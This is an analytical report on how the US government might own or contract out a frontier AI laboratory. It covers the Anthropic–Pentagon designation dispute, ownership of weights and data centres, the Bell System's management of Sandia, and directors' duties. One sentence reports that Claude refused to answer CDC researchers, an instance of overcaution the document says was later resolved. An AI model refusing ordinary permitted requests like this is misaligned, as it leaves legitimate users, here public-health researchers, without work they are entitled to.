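The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

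The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority decided that this did not require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it did. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer CDC researchers and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation. Both points are weaker than they sound, because Anthropic had resolved the CDC problem and, in the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation.

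According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't touch the model afterwards. A company that trained a model in a government building, on government chips, would have the same influence over it, so government ownership of the site and the weights would not remove that risk. Officials would also need authority over the training and enough expertise to use it.

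Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, criticises how far this could go, since a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills might also count as a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic said the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards and let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

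The opposing view, which Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that a company can turn down military work but should not take it and keep control over how the military uses the product. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He thinks the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps that control. That is a reasonable concern for a commander, but it is a better reason to end the contract than to forbid every military contractor to deal with the company.

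The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures, including the orders that the Energy Department and several other agencies gave in February and March. The designation under the 2018 law still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts, and the Pentagon had set 30 September as its deadline for ending its Anthropic-related activities. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

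Michael's position hadn't softened. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company's products were "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post that quotes the interview. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. Elsewhere in the government, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, in the spring.

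### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Under the Act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Other provisions allow the government to lend money, commit to purchases, put its own equipment in private plants and demand information from industry. The original 1950 law allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

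Unusually, the Pentagon wanted a product that Anthropic already sold, but without terms that Anthropic insisted on. The Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders allows a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that a supplier can't use its terms to avoid filling an order for national defence. The government's position would have been weaker if it had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to be more compliant, because that would have been an order for a new product.

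An order to run a laboratory would be harder to defend. The same regulation lets a supplier reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, and frontier AI companies don't run laboratories for customers. The Act itself is broader, since it covers anyone the president finds capable of the work, and an administration could rewrite the regulation. But most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years, which makes them a poor basis for the relationship between the government and a laboratory operator, which usually lasts decades. An order for a finished model would be easier to enforce, but the company would only be supplying a product against its will, not running a laboratory.

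### Whether the deals lead to an operating contract

The companies are acquiring some of the qualifications they would need to run a government laboratory. Anthropic has a facility clearance and experience building models for classified work, and several weapons laboratories share an OpenAI product. If DOE ever looked for a company to run an AI laboratory, officials would already know people at both companies.

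But the deals mostly strengthen the companies as vendors. They get laboratories used to products the companies own, often with the companies paying, and they don't give the government the training code or the skill to make a successor. Even if a government holds the weights, its model will become outdated. Poland faces a similar problem with Maven, battlefield software that it bought from the American firm Palantir in November 2026 for about $300 million over five years. Its defence minister said Poland would keep the servers and the data. Banner and Backbone's newsletter, *This Week in Palantalk*, replies that this doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland could do if it wanted to leave in the third year.

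The Pentagon also has less need of an operator if vendors will accept "all lawful uses", because that clause gives it much of the freedom it would have in its own laboratory without the cost of building one. Hegseth replied to Anthropic that he had other vendors, and he would lose some of that bargaining power if he depended on one company to run a laboratory. In its account of the Genesis Mission, OpenAI assigns "shared infrastructure" to the government and "frontier capabilities" to industry, which is how a vendor would divide the work.

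The appeals court's reasoning about training could support the opposite conclusion. If the government can't trust a model because a private company decided how to train it, the government has a reason to direct the training of one itself, and it would probably need one of these companies to do the work. So far, though, the Pentagon has dealt with the problem by changing suppliers.

The companies may not want the job either. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it kept its two limits. An operator would have less room to refuse than a vendor, so a company's main protection would be to negotiate a narrow mission before signing. A laboratory that only tested models or did civilian science would raise few of the questions that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, so a company with Anthropic's views could accept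 it much more easily than a weapons laboratory.

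## What the government would have to own

At Los Alamos or Sandia, the government owns what would be hardest to replace, such as plutonium facilities, test equipment and classified designs. An AI laboratory also has a site and equipment, but most of its value is in its files and the skill of the people who produced them. The government could own some of these assets and would have to lease or license others.

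| Asset | Could the state own it? | Could it lease or license it? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power | Yes, and it already has suitable sites | Yes | Decades |
| Chips | Yes, if Congress pays | Yes, from a cloud company | Perhaps three to six years |
| Training code | Mainly code written at public expense | Yes, if the company agrees | Months, without updates |
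| Data | Its own records, and collections it pays for | In part, because publishers and customers have rights too | Varies |
| Model weights | Yes, if it pays for the training and the contract says so | Yes, as a copy | Perhaps a year at the frontier |
| Knowledge of how to train the next model | Only what staff write down | It can pay the people who have it | As long as they stay and keep working |

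The code is harder to transfer than it looks because the company's engineers would keep changing it. If the company handed over a copy when it signed the contract, that copy would soon be out of date. A useful licence would have to cover later versions, which the company would be even less willing to share.

Training data comes with conditions set by others. A publisher that licensed its archive to an AI company did not necessarily agree to let a government laboratory use it, and the companies have promised to limit how they use customers' conversations. Government records are simpler, because no company has the classified ones and the state could own any training set that the laboratory's staff built from them.

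If the company brings its existing model, ownership of the weights is harder to settle, partly because a cloud partner may already hold a licence to them.

### The price of one site

The physical assets raise fewer legal questions but are extremely expensive. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private companies will spend more than $100 billion on a campus with 1.8 gigawatts of power on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. That is about $56 billion per gigawatt, and one gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes.

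OpenAI's plans imply a similar figure. Its chief global affairs officer told the White House science office that the company had committed $500 billion to 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt (Lehane 2025). These figures are for a site's total power. The Paducah partners expect just over 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity from their 1.8, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, so their project would cost about $83 billion per gigawatt of computing. Anyone comparing projects has to check whether the developer is counting total power or computing capacity.

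In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At the Paducah price, a site that size would cost about $53 billion. Congress has recently given the Energy Department around $50 billion a year, roughly half of it for the NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency. One site would cost about as much as the department's budget for one year or the NNSA's for two. If construction took five years, it would use about a fifth of the department's budget each year.

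The companies spend far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend $53 billion in less than four weeks. Congress could provide the money, but reallocating the Energy Department's existing funds would not be enough.

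A public laboratory a tenth this size would cost about $5 billion and could test models, adapt them to classified work and train smaller ones. It couldn't keep up with the companies in training the most capable models, so the government has to decide what the laboratory is for before deciding what it needs to own.

### Paying for the chips again

Most of the money goes to equipment that doesn't last. A spokesperson for Brookfield, the investment firm developing Paducah, estimated that 30% of the $100 billion would pay for construction and power and the rest for servers, chips and other equipment (WTOP News, *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant*, 2026). On the same split, the $53 billion site would need about $16 billion for buildings and power and $37 billion for equipment.

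Cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. If the equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost the government more than $7 billion a year, over a quarter of the NNSA's budget. If the laboratory needed new chips every three years to stay competitive, the cost would be about $12 billion a year, or nearly half the budget. These estimates are rough, since some equipment outlives the chips and prices could rise or fall.

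Chips lose value long before they break. A site has a fixed supply of electricity, and each new generation of chips does more work with the same amount, so an old chip that still works takes up power that a new one would use better. A laboratory can use old chips for years to answer users' questions or run small experiments, but training its main model on them would take more time and electricity than a competitor would need with new ones.

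The private projects plan to replace the computing equipment while keeping the buildings. OpenAI will be the customer at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, under a 20-year lease, and the developer, SB Energy (2026), quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the site's computing equipment "can be upgraded repeatedly". If each set of equipment lasts five years, the $53 billion site would need four sets over 20 years. These would cost nearly $150 billion at today's prices, compared with $16 billion for the buildings and power.

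Congress normally decides spending one year at a time, and it often starts the year with a stopgap law that keeps agencies' funding at the previous year's level. A particle accelerator can run fewer experiments when money is short, but an AI laboratory that missed a round of chips would fall behind and might not catch up. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that a one-time purchase of chips risks leaving researchers with a resource that is "plentiful but obsolete". They were writing about shared computers for academics, who can often manage with older machines, so the problem would be worse for a laboratory that had to match OpenAI or Google.

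Renting chips would move the risk of obsolescence to the supplier, which would charge for taking it. Congress might still have to provide a large sum at the start, because federal budget rules generally count the full cost of a long lease upfront if it amounts to a purchase.

### A site the state builds

In the design closest to Los Alamos, the government pays for the site and the chips and hires a company to run them. The main advantage is that the government could change operators without moving the laboratory. The government would also control physical access, the networks and staff vetting, and no other customers would compete for the chips.

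Time is a serious drawback, as well as cost. SB Energy broke ground in Ohio in March 2026 with private money and strong support from the administration. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 2028 as the date for the first 800 megawatts. A public project would first need money from Congress, so a site approved in 2027 would probably not train large models before the end of the decade.

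### A government enclave inside a company's data center

The government could avoid most of the construction and start the laboratory much sooner by taking over part of a data center that a company already uses. It would pay for a separate area with its own networks and cleared staff. The company would replace the chips as part of its normal business.

The separation could be partly physical and partly built into the chips. "Confidential computing" uses protected areas of the hardware to hide a program's data from whoever runs the rest of the machine. In theory, a cloud company could host a government model without being able to read its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked this kind of protection for weights, code and data fourth among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof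 hardware module for weights eighth. Both still need work, so it would be risky for a government to rely on them today. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories.

Hardware protection would be less effective if the host were also the operator, because the operator's staff would need access to the model to train it. The government would also be a tenant of the company it was trying to direct. If the relationship broke down, the government would have to leave and the operator would keep the site.

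An enclave would fit the rules for federally funded research centers better than those for management and operating contracts. A locked suite with government guards might count as a facility that the government controls, but it would be harder to argue that a set of reserved servers does.

OpenAI proposed a variation in the same letter. Lehane said the government faced a growing shortage of AI chips in its classified cloud systems and suggested a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's data center program. Private investors would help pay for data centers built for classified government AI, outside the limits of the big cloud companies. The shortage may well be real, but OpenAI would benefit from this solution, and the letter doesn't specify who would own the centers.

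### Private money on federal land

The administration has chosen a third design, in which the government provides land and private companies pay for everything on it. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. That July it chose four of them (Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina), and it later added a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

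The Ohio project is the furthest along and the only one that involves a frontier AI company. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank and has committed to pay for faster cleanup of the site. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, partly on federal and partly on private land. OpenAI, which owns a stake in SB Energy, will be the customer for 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The government owns part of the land but has announced no share in the computers or in what OpenAI trains on them.

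Progress elsewhere is slower:

- At Paducah, Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, but in July it was still discussing who would use it. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, and the partners say 2032.
- At Savannah River, the NNSA picked the engineering contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. That is not a final award, as MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* points out.
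- At Oak Ridge, the department received proposals and is turning them down for now to concentrate on its leases in Ohio and Kentucky, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge — for now* (2026).
- The Army asked on 19 November for proposals for nine bases, due in January 2027. It is offering 25-year leases and will not consider a data center without a power plant, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

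The Army's request comes closest to a public laboratory's needs, because the Army's first preference is for a secure data center that can handle classified work. But the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that under the law behind the request, the base would lease out property rather than buy computing. These leases normally last up to five years, and the military can revoke them. The Army secretary can waive both limits, and a company investing billions would presumably insist on both waivers.

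This design costs the public very little, but it also gives the government very little that it could use to run a laboratory. Under the Oak Ridge offer, the tenant would have owned the data center and decommissioned it at the end, so the department might not have inherited even the building.

The government could ask for more in a lease. When the department offered land in Idaho, applicants could propose to supply it with computing resources (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). If the Paducah lease reserved 5% of the campus for public use, the government would have about 90 megawatts, which would cost around $5 billion to build. The developer would want something in return, perhaps a lower rent, but the request would be much easier to make before the lease was signed than afterwards.

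### Why the weights matter more than the building

The companies don't insist on owning buildings. OpenAI will be a tenant in what may be one of the world's largest data centers, but it still owns its models. Owning a data hall would also give the government much less control over the work than owning a plutonium facility does, because a data hall is much less specialised. One company's hall can usually run another's model if the chips are suitable.

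If the government fell out with its operator and owned the building and the chips but not the weights, it would have to find another company with a model to run there. If it owned the weights and rented the building, it could copy them to another secure site and keep using the model. Owning the weights would put the government in a much stronger position and cost less to maintain.

Owning the weights would give the government only the existing model. The weights don't show how the staff chose and cleaned the data, the order of the training stages, or which expensive experiments failed. The government could train the model further for new tasks, but it would need that knowledge to build a successor.

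A contract could secure some of the operator's know-how. The government could own the training records, the saved intermediate versions of the model, the data-processing software and the notes on failed runs, and require the operator to deliver them throughout the work. It could then pay a second team to repeat a small training run using only those materials. If the team failed, the government would know that something was missing while the operator was still there to supply it. The government would still depend on the operator's staff for knowledge that nobody can write down.

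The strongest argument for owning the site anyway is that secure computing capacity is scarce and takes years to build. A government that had the weights but nowhere to run them would depend on a cloud company. But a long lease on a secure site could also solve that problem, as long as the landlord was not the operator and could not end the lease during a dispute.

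## The Bell System at Sandia: running a weapons laboratory without a fee

The closest precedent for a dominant technology company running a government laboratory is the Bell System, which managed Sandia, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee. Sandia engineered the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The Bell System, AT&T's telephone group, dominated US telephone service, made its own equipment through Western Electric and did its research at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

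### Why the government went to a telephone company

Sandia began in 1945 as an outpost of Los Alamos, where a team called Z Division assembled the first atomic bombs. Inspections over the next two years shocked David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, because the large stockpile that he and the military had assumed was ready did not exist. According to Furman, Lilienthal wanted to turn the bomb into a weapon that the military could use in the field, and thought this would take factory managers as well as scientists.

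The University of California ran Sandia under an informal extension of its Los Alamos contract and had never been happy about it. In 1947 Robert Underhill, of the university's board of regents, complained that the Sandia matter had "gotten out of hand" and that the university couldn't protect its own interests or the government's at a branch site. When Sandia became a separate branch of Los Alamos in April 1948, the university asked to be released, and its regents argued that a university should not make ordnance in peacetime. The scientists on Los Alamos's technical board also wanted the split, because Sandia needed engineering and commercial management that a university could not supply.

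The AEC considered several firms before choosing the Bell System, which had both a research laboratory and a large manufacturer. Much of the advice the AEC received came from Bell itself. Mervin Kelly, the executive vice president of Bell Laboratories, studied Sandia's management for the AEC and the military, and his findings supported a change. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories, sat on the AEC's General Advisory Committee. The sponsor of an AI laboratory could easily end up relying on advice from its future contractor too, since many of the people who know how to run such a laboratory work for companies that might want the contract.

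Lilienthal thought a personal request from President Truman would help, and sent him several drafts to choose from. On 13 May, Truman sent a five-sentence letter to Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president (White House, 1949). He called the work a vital part of the atomic weapons program and urgent for national defence, hoped that the company would take it on, and told Wilson that he had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest." He left money and terms to the AEC.

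### Wilson's conditions

Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson at home on 30 May. According to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab*, Wilson raised an antitrust suit against the company, his preference for taking neither profit nor fee, and the amount of defence work AT&T already had.

The Justice Department had filed the suit in January, four months before Truman's letter. It wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, and Western Electric to give up its half of Bell Laboratories. Wilson pointed out that the AEC wanted the company because of the same combination the government's lawyers were trying to break up. He worried that the Justice Department would use the Sandia contract against AT&T in court. The AEC's lawyers went to see Justice officials on 6 June, and the officials said they had no antitrust objection to the contract.

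Wilson still wanted protection against bad publicity. He asked for the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and for a statement explaining the decision to shareholders. He also wanted Truman to know about his concerns, in case a reporter asked the president about the suit and got an answer that hurt the company.

His refusal of a fee was also partly about publicity. Critics had called arms makers "merchants of death" after the First World War, and the accusation had hurt the chemical company DuPont. AT&T didn't want people to think it was profiting from atomic bombs.

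General James McCormack, the head of the AEC's military division, argued for paying a fee. He thought it would let the AEC criticise the company's work and make it "pay for blunders". Fred Lack, who negotiated for Western Electric, refused. In return for giving up the fee, he wanted the company to be free to run Sandia by "good industrial practice" instead of detailed rules about costs. The AEC had sent him a long draft, similar to its contract with the manufacturer Bendix, but he thought the whole agreement might fit on a page. The AEC gave him most of what he wanted. It saved a fee that would have been small next to Sandia's costs, but gave up much of its control over how the company spent money there.

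### What the contract provided

Wilson accepted on 1 July, and the parties completed the contract in early October. It ran at first until the end of 1953.

Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, solely to run the laboratory. It paid the legal minimum of $1,000 for all the shares, and the subsidiary put the money into savings bonds. The government owned the buildings and furniture. According to Furman, when a United States marshal asked about the company's assets in 1979, staff showed him a box containing a $1,000 bond.

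On 1 November 1949 about 1,700 people moved from the university's payroll to Sandia Corporation's. The Bell System sent only 14 of its own staff, less than 1% of the total. The number rose to about 70 by 1953, but in 1987 it was 13 out of 8,200. Most of them held senior jobs, and all nine presidents of Sandia up to 1987 had come from Bell Laboratories or Western Electric. The Bell System supplied management and specialist help to a laboratory that already had its workforce.

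The government reimbursed all of Sandia Corporation's costs unless the corporation's senior officers were guilty of "willful misconduct or bad faith", while other contractors had long lists of costs that the government would not cover. Sandia Corporation drew the money straight from a government bank account.

Western Electric also insisted on protection from lawsuits. A nuclear accident could cost far more than the $10 million the contract authorised, and the company feared that this limit would also cap payments for claims. The comptroller general, who rules on whether agencies may spend money, decided that it would not. The AEC could pay for injuries and damage to outsiders even when the contractor's negligence had caused them. Part of the argument was that Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 knowing that contractors made atomic weapons, so the AEC must be able to offer terms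 a contractor would accept. An agency that wanted to protect an AI operator would need to find a similar legal basis or ask Congress for one.

The rules on inventions favoured the government. The AEC decided whether to patent inventions by Sandia's staff and who would own the patents. Western Electric licensed its own patents to the government free of charge for use in atomic weapons, and AT&T got a non-exclusive licence to the government's patents on Sandia inventions. Sandia Corporation also had to preserve its drawings, designs, data and correspondence and hand them over on request. A contract for an AI laboratory could use almost the same wording for training records and code.

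AT&T agreed to make no money from selling goods or services to Sandia, except communications equipment. This ban lasted until October 1983.

### What the company got instead of money

Furman concludes that AT&T had little to gain except the government's goodwill. She was writing for Sandia while AT&T still ran it, so she had some reason to be generous to the company, but the terms mostly support her. The patent licence was worth something, though other firms could get the same rights. AT&T also gained experience of weapons work and the freedom to manage as it liked.

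The goodwill may have been worth more than either. In a memo dated 15 August 1949, Wilson recorded what Lilienthal had told him about a talk with Truman. Lilienthal had hinted that the Justice Department did not plan to press the suit. Wilson had formally accepted the job six weeks earlier, so the hint can't explain his acceptance, but he got it before the company signed the contract.

Little happened in court for the next two years. In February 1952 Kelly, who had written the report on Sandia's management, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. The attorney general refused. Greene (1983), the judge who later approved AT&T's break-up, recounts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* that the company tried again with the Eisenhower administration. In 1953 a new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, sent the attorney general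 a letter, prepared by AT&T, arguing that separating Western Electric from AT&T would disrupt "critical defense projects".

The two sides settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty, and could not enter any business except regulated communications services.

Some accounts give Sandia part of the credit for the settlement. The website History of Computer Communications lists Sandia and AT&T's missile work among the reasons the Pentagon found the company indispensable and lobbied for it. But AT&T had much bigger defence contracts. *Time* reported on Air Force agreements worth $240 million a year to build and run a telephone network for air defence. The Pentagon would probably have supported AT&T even if another firm had been running Sandia. The Justice Department had another reason to settle. According to the Federal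 Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, had told the department that a sale of Western Electric was unnecessary.

The government filed a second antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974. When the case went to trial in 1981, AT&T had been running Sandia for more than 30 years. The Pentagon warned that breaking up the company would harm national security, and several cabinet departments urged President Reagan to drop the case. The head of the antitrust division went ahead anyway. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies in exchange for permission to enter other businesses, including computers.

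Sandia therefore seems to have helped AT&T a little, and the company's defence work as a whole helped it more. Wilson's memo shows that he had the antitrust case in mind when he offered to work for nothing. An agency that got the same offer from an AI company would need to ask what else the company wanted from the government. This would apply to Google, for example, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search.

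### Why AT&T left

AT&T announced on 5 May 1992 that it would not seek another contract when the current one ended in September 1993. It gave little public explanation, and the best account of its reasons comes from Sandia's president, Al Narath, who had returned to the laboratory from Bell Laboratories in 1989. In Sandia Lab News' *AT&T's Departure* (1992), he said that AT&T was "no longer a monopoly" and had to consider its competitors. It now depended on selling services to many customers, and bad publicity from a weapons laboratory could put some of them off. Narath also thought Sandia no longer needed AT&T as it once had, and that other companies could do the job.

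The government had also changed its side of the bargain. After serious environmental and health problems at other weapons sites, DOE, which had inherited the laboratories from the AEC, supervised its contractors more closely and pushed them to accept liability for accidents and pollution. A Sandia vice president confirmed that the push on liability worried AT&T, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. The company had given up a fee in 1949 in return for freedom and protection from lawsuits, but by 1992 it was losing some of both while still receiving no fee.

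AT&T did not object to the research itself. Its chairman, Robert Allen, wrote to Sandia's staff that he wanted the two organisations to keep working together (Sandia Lab News, 1992).

### What changed under Martin Marietta

Six firms competed for the new five-year contract, which covered about $9 billion of work, according to Engineering News-Record's *Sandia M&O contract attracts six bidders*. DOE chose Martin Marietta, an aerospace company that already ran the department's Oak Ridge laboratory. The company took a fee of $10.3 million in the first year, less than 1% of Sandia's annual budget. Later fees depended on DOE's reviews of its performance, which gave the government the leverage McCormack had wanted in 1949.

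The new parent, Martin Marietta, did just over 70% of its work for defence (Sandia Lab News' *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993)), so a weapons laboratory was closer to its main business than to AT&T's. It also planned to turn more of Sandia's technology into commercial products. Its successor, Lockheed Martin, later lobbied to keep the contract.

Martin Marietta took over the existing subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, and kept Narath as president. The subsidiary had its own pension trust and union agreements, so the staff did not have to change employer. Its board combined company executives with outside experts, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*.

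### Whether an AI company could do the same

AT&T could afford to work without a fee because its telephone business was a monopoly with regulated prices. It charged more than cost for some services, such as long-distance calls, to keep others cheap, and for most of the period no competitor could take advantage if its best managers were busy elsewhere. Alphabet is the nearest modern equivalent, because its advertising profits could easily cover the effort of running a laboratory, but it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI. Those two companies depend on investors to pay for much of their growth and would find it harder to justify working without a fee.

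The money may matter less than the people, since the government would reimburse most of the costs. AT&T had to lend Sandia only a few dozen managers, but a new laboratory for training frontier models would need researchers from the company's own teams, possibly hundreds. The nearest equivalent to AT&T's job would be to take over an existing AI group at a national laboratory and improve how it was run. An AI company could probably do that without weakening its own work much.

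AT&T also had little commercial use for the nuclear bomb parts that Sandia made. After 1956, the antitrust settlement kept the company out of most businesses other than telephones, so it couldn't do much with Sandia's inventions. AT&T's business was less separate from Sandia's work after 1984, and the company began to take an interest in commercialising the laboratory's technology. Martin Marietta's business overlapped more with Sandia's work, and it still ran the laboratory successfully, but it sold weapons mainly to the same government that owned Sandia.

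An AI company's government and commercial work would be much closer together than AT&T's were. A method that improved the government's model would probably improve the company's own products too. A ban on sales to the laboratory, like the one AT&T accepted, would also be hard to apply. AT&T's ban exempted communications equipment, which Sandia needed but did not exist to produce. In an AI laboratory, staff would most want to buy the operator's model, so exempting it would remove most of the point of the ban. A laboratory with a narrow job, such as simulating nuclear weapons, would be easier to separate from the company's business than one that trained general models.

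The last condition is a stable parent company. AT&T's ownership and main business hardly changed in its first 35 years of running Sandia, and it kept the laboratory through its own break-up. None of the AI companies has a comparable record. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Anthropic was founded only in 2021. But Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, only two years after taking over Sandia (Sandia National Laboratories, 2013), and Sandia Corporation carried on under the merged company. A subsidiary with its own staff, pensions and contracts can therefore survive substantial changes to its parent.

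An AI company might find it harder than AT&T did to keep its subsidiary separate, because shares are a much larger part of an AI researcher's pay. Sandia's staff could join AT&T's savings and share-ownership plans, but their pensions were held apart from the parent's. If the government wanted the staff to stay when the parent changed, it would need to replace their income from shares with something the new operator could also provide.

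The AEC offered AT&T wide freedom, full reimbursement and protection from almost all lawsuits. A government hiring an AI company today would probably want close control over training and security, and might expect the operator to accept some of the blame for accidents. AT&T was unhappy with those terms in 1992, so the government would probably have to pay a fee.

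## What the companies owe their shareholders and their stated missions

When AT&T agreed to run Sandia for no fee, its president wanted a statement explaining the decision to shareholders. The directors of an AI company would need an explanation too, because a laboratory contract would take up some of the company's best people and pay very little for them. OpenAI's business, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law would almost certainly let their directors sign such a contract, but keeping the support of investors and staff would be harder.

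### Directors of an ordinary corporation

Directors of an ordinary corporation must pursue long-term value for its stockholders, and may look after the public only as a means to that end. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about directors' duties, restated this rule in July in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

The business judgment rule can protect directors who agree to work for nothing, although their duty to shareholders, taken alone, seems to forbid it. Courts don't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision and acted in good faith. A shareholder who complains of carelessness has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness. A bad bargain is unlawful only if it is "waste", and for that the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever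 for what it gave". An AI company that ran a laboratory would get its costs back, along with security-cleared staff and an early view of what agencies want to buy.

The directors could still get into trouble by giving the wrong reason. In 2010 eBay, a minority shareholder in Craigslist, persuaded the same court to cancel a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders said they had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture. The court held that a for-profit company's directors couldn't pursue that aim at the expense of its value to stockholders. Alphabet's directors could therefore approve a no-fee laboratory because they expected it to help the business over ten years, but they would be taking a risk if the minutes showed that they did it for the country and expected shareholders to lose.

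### The balancing duty

The directors of a public benefit corporation can be more open about their reasons. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director interested, so founders who sit on the board can meet this test even if they hold stock.

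The case Cook decided shows how strong this protection is. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered a new loan if they could also convert about $109 million of existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The deal would raise the lenders' stake from about a quarter of the company to about 85%. Stockholders who owned more than half the shares objected, but the board never gave them a vote. Cook dismissed the lawsuit before trial. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent, and he read the "sound judgment" condition as the old test for waste.

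A laboratory contract with a tiny fee would cost shareholders far less in proportion than that deal did, so it would probably survive a challenge. But the precedent is limited, because MPower needed the money urgently, which Anthropic couldn't claim, and the plaintiffs complained only about the price, not that the directors had ignored the other two interests. The law firm Weil notes that there are still few Delaware decisions on the duties of these directors. Another firm, Reed Smith, advises boards to keep a clear record of how they weighed all three interests. For a laboratory, the board would have to record what the company expected to lose and how the work served its stated purpose.

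Few people could sue in any case. The statute gives members of the public no claim against directors, even if the stated benefit is meant to help them. To enforce the balancing duty, a stockholder needs at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. Those funds are much more likely to complain about low earnings than about neglect of the stated benefit.

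### Who controls each company

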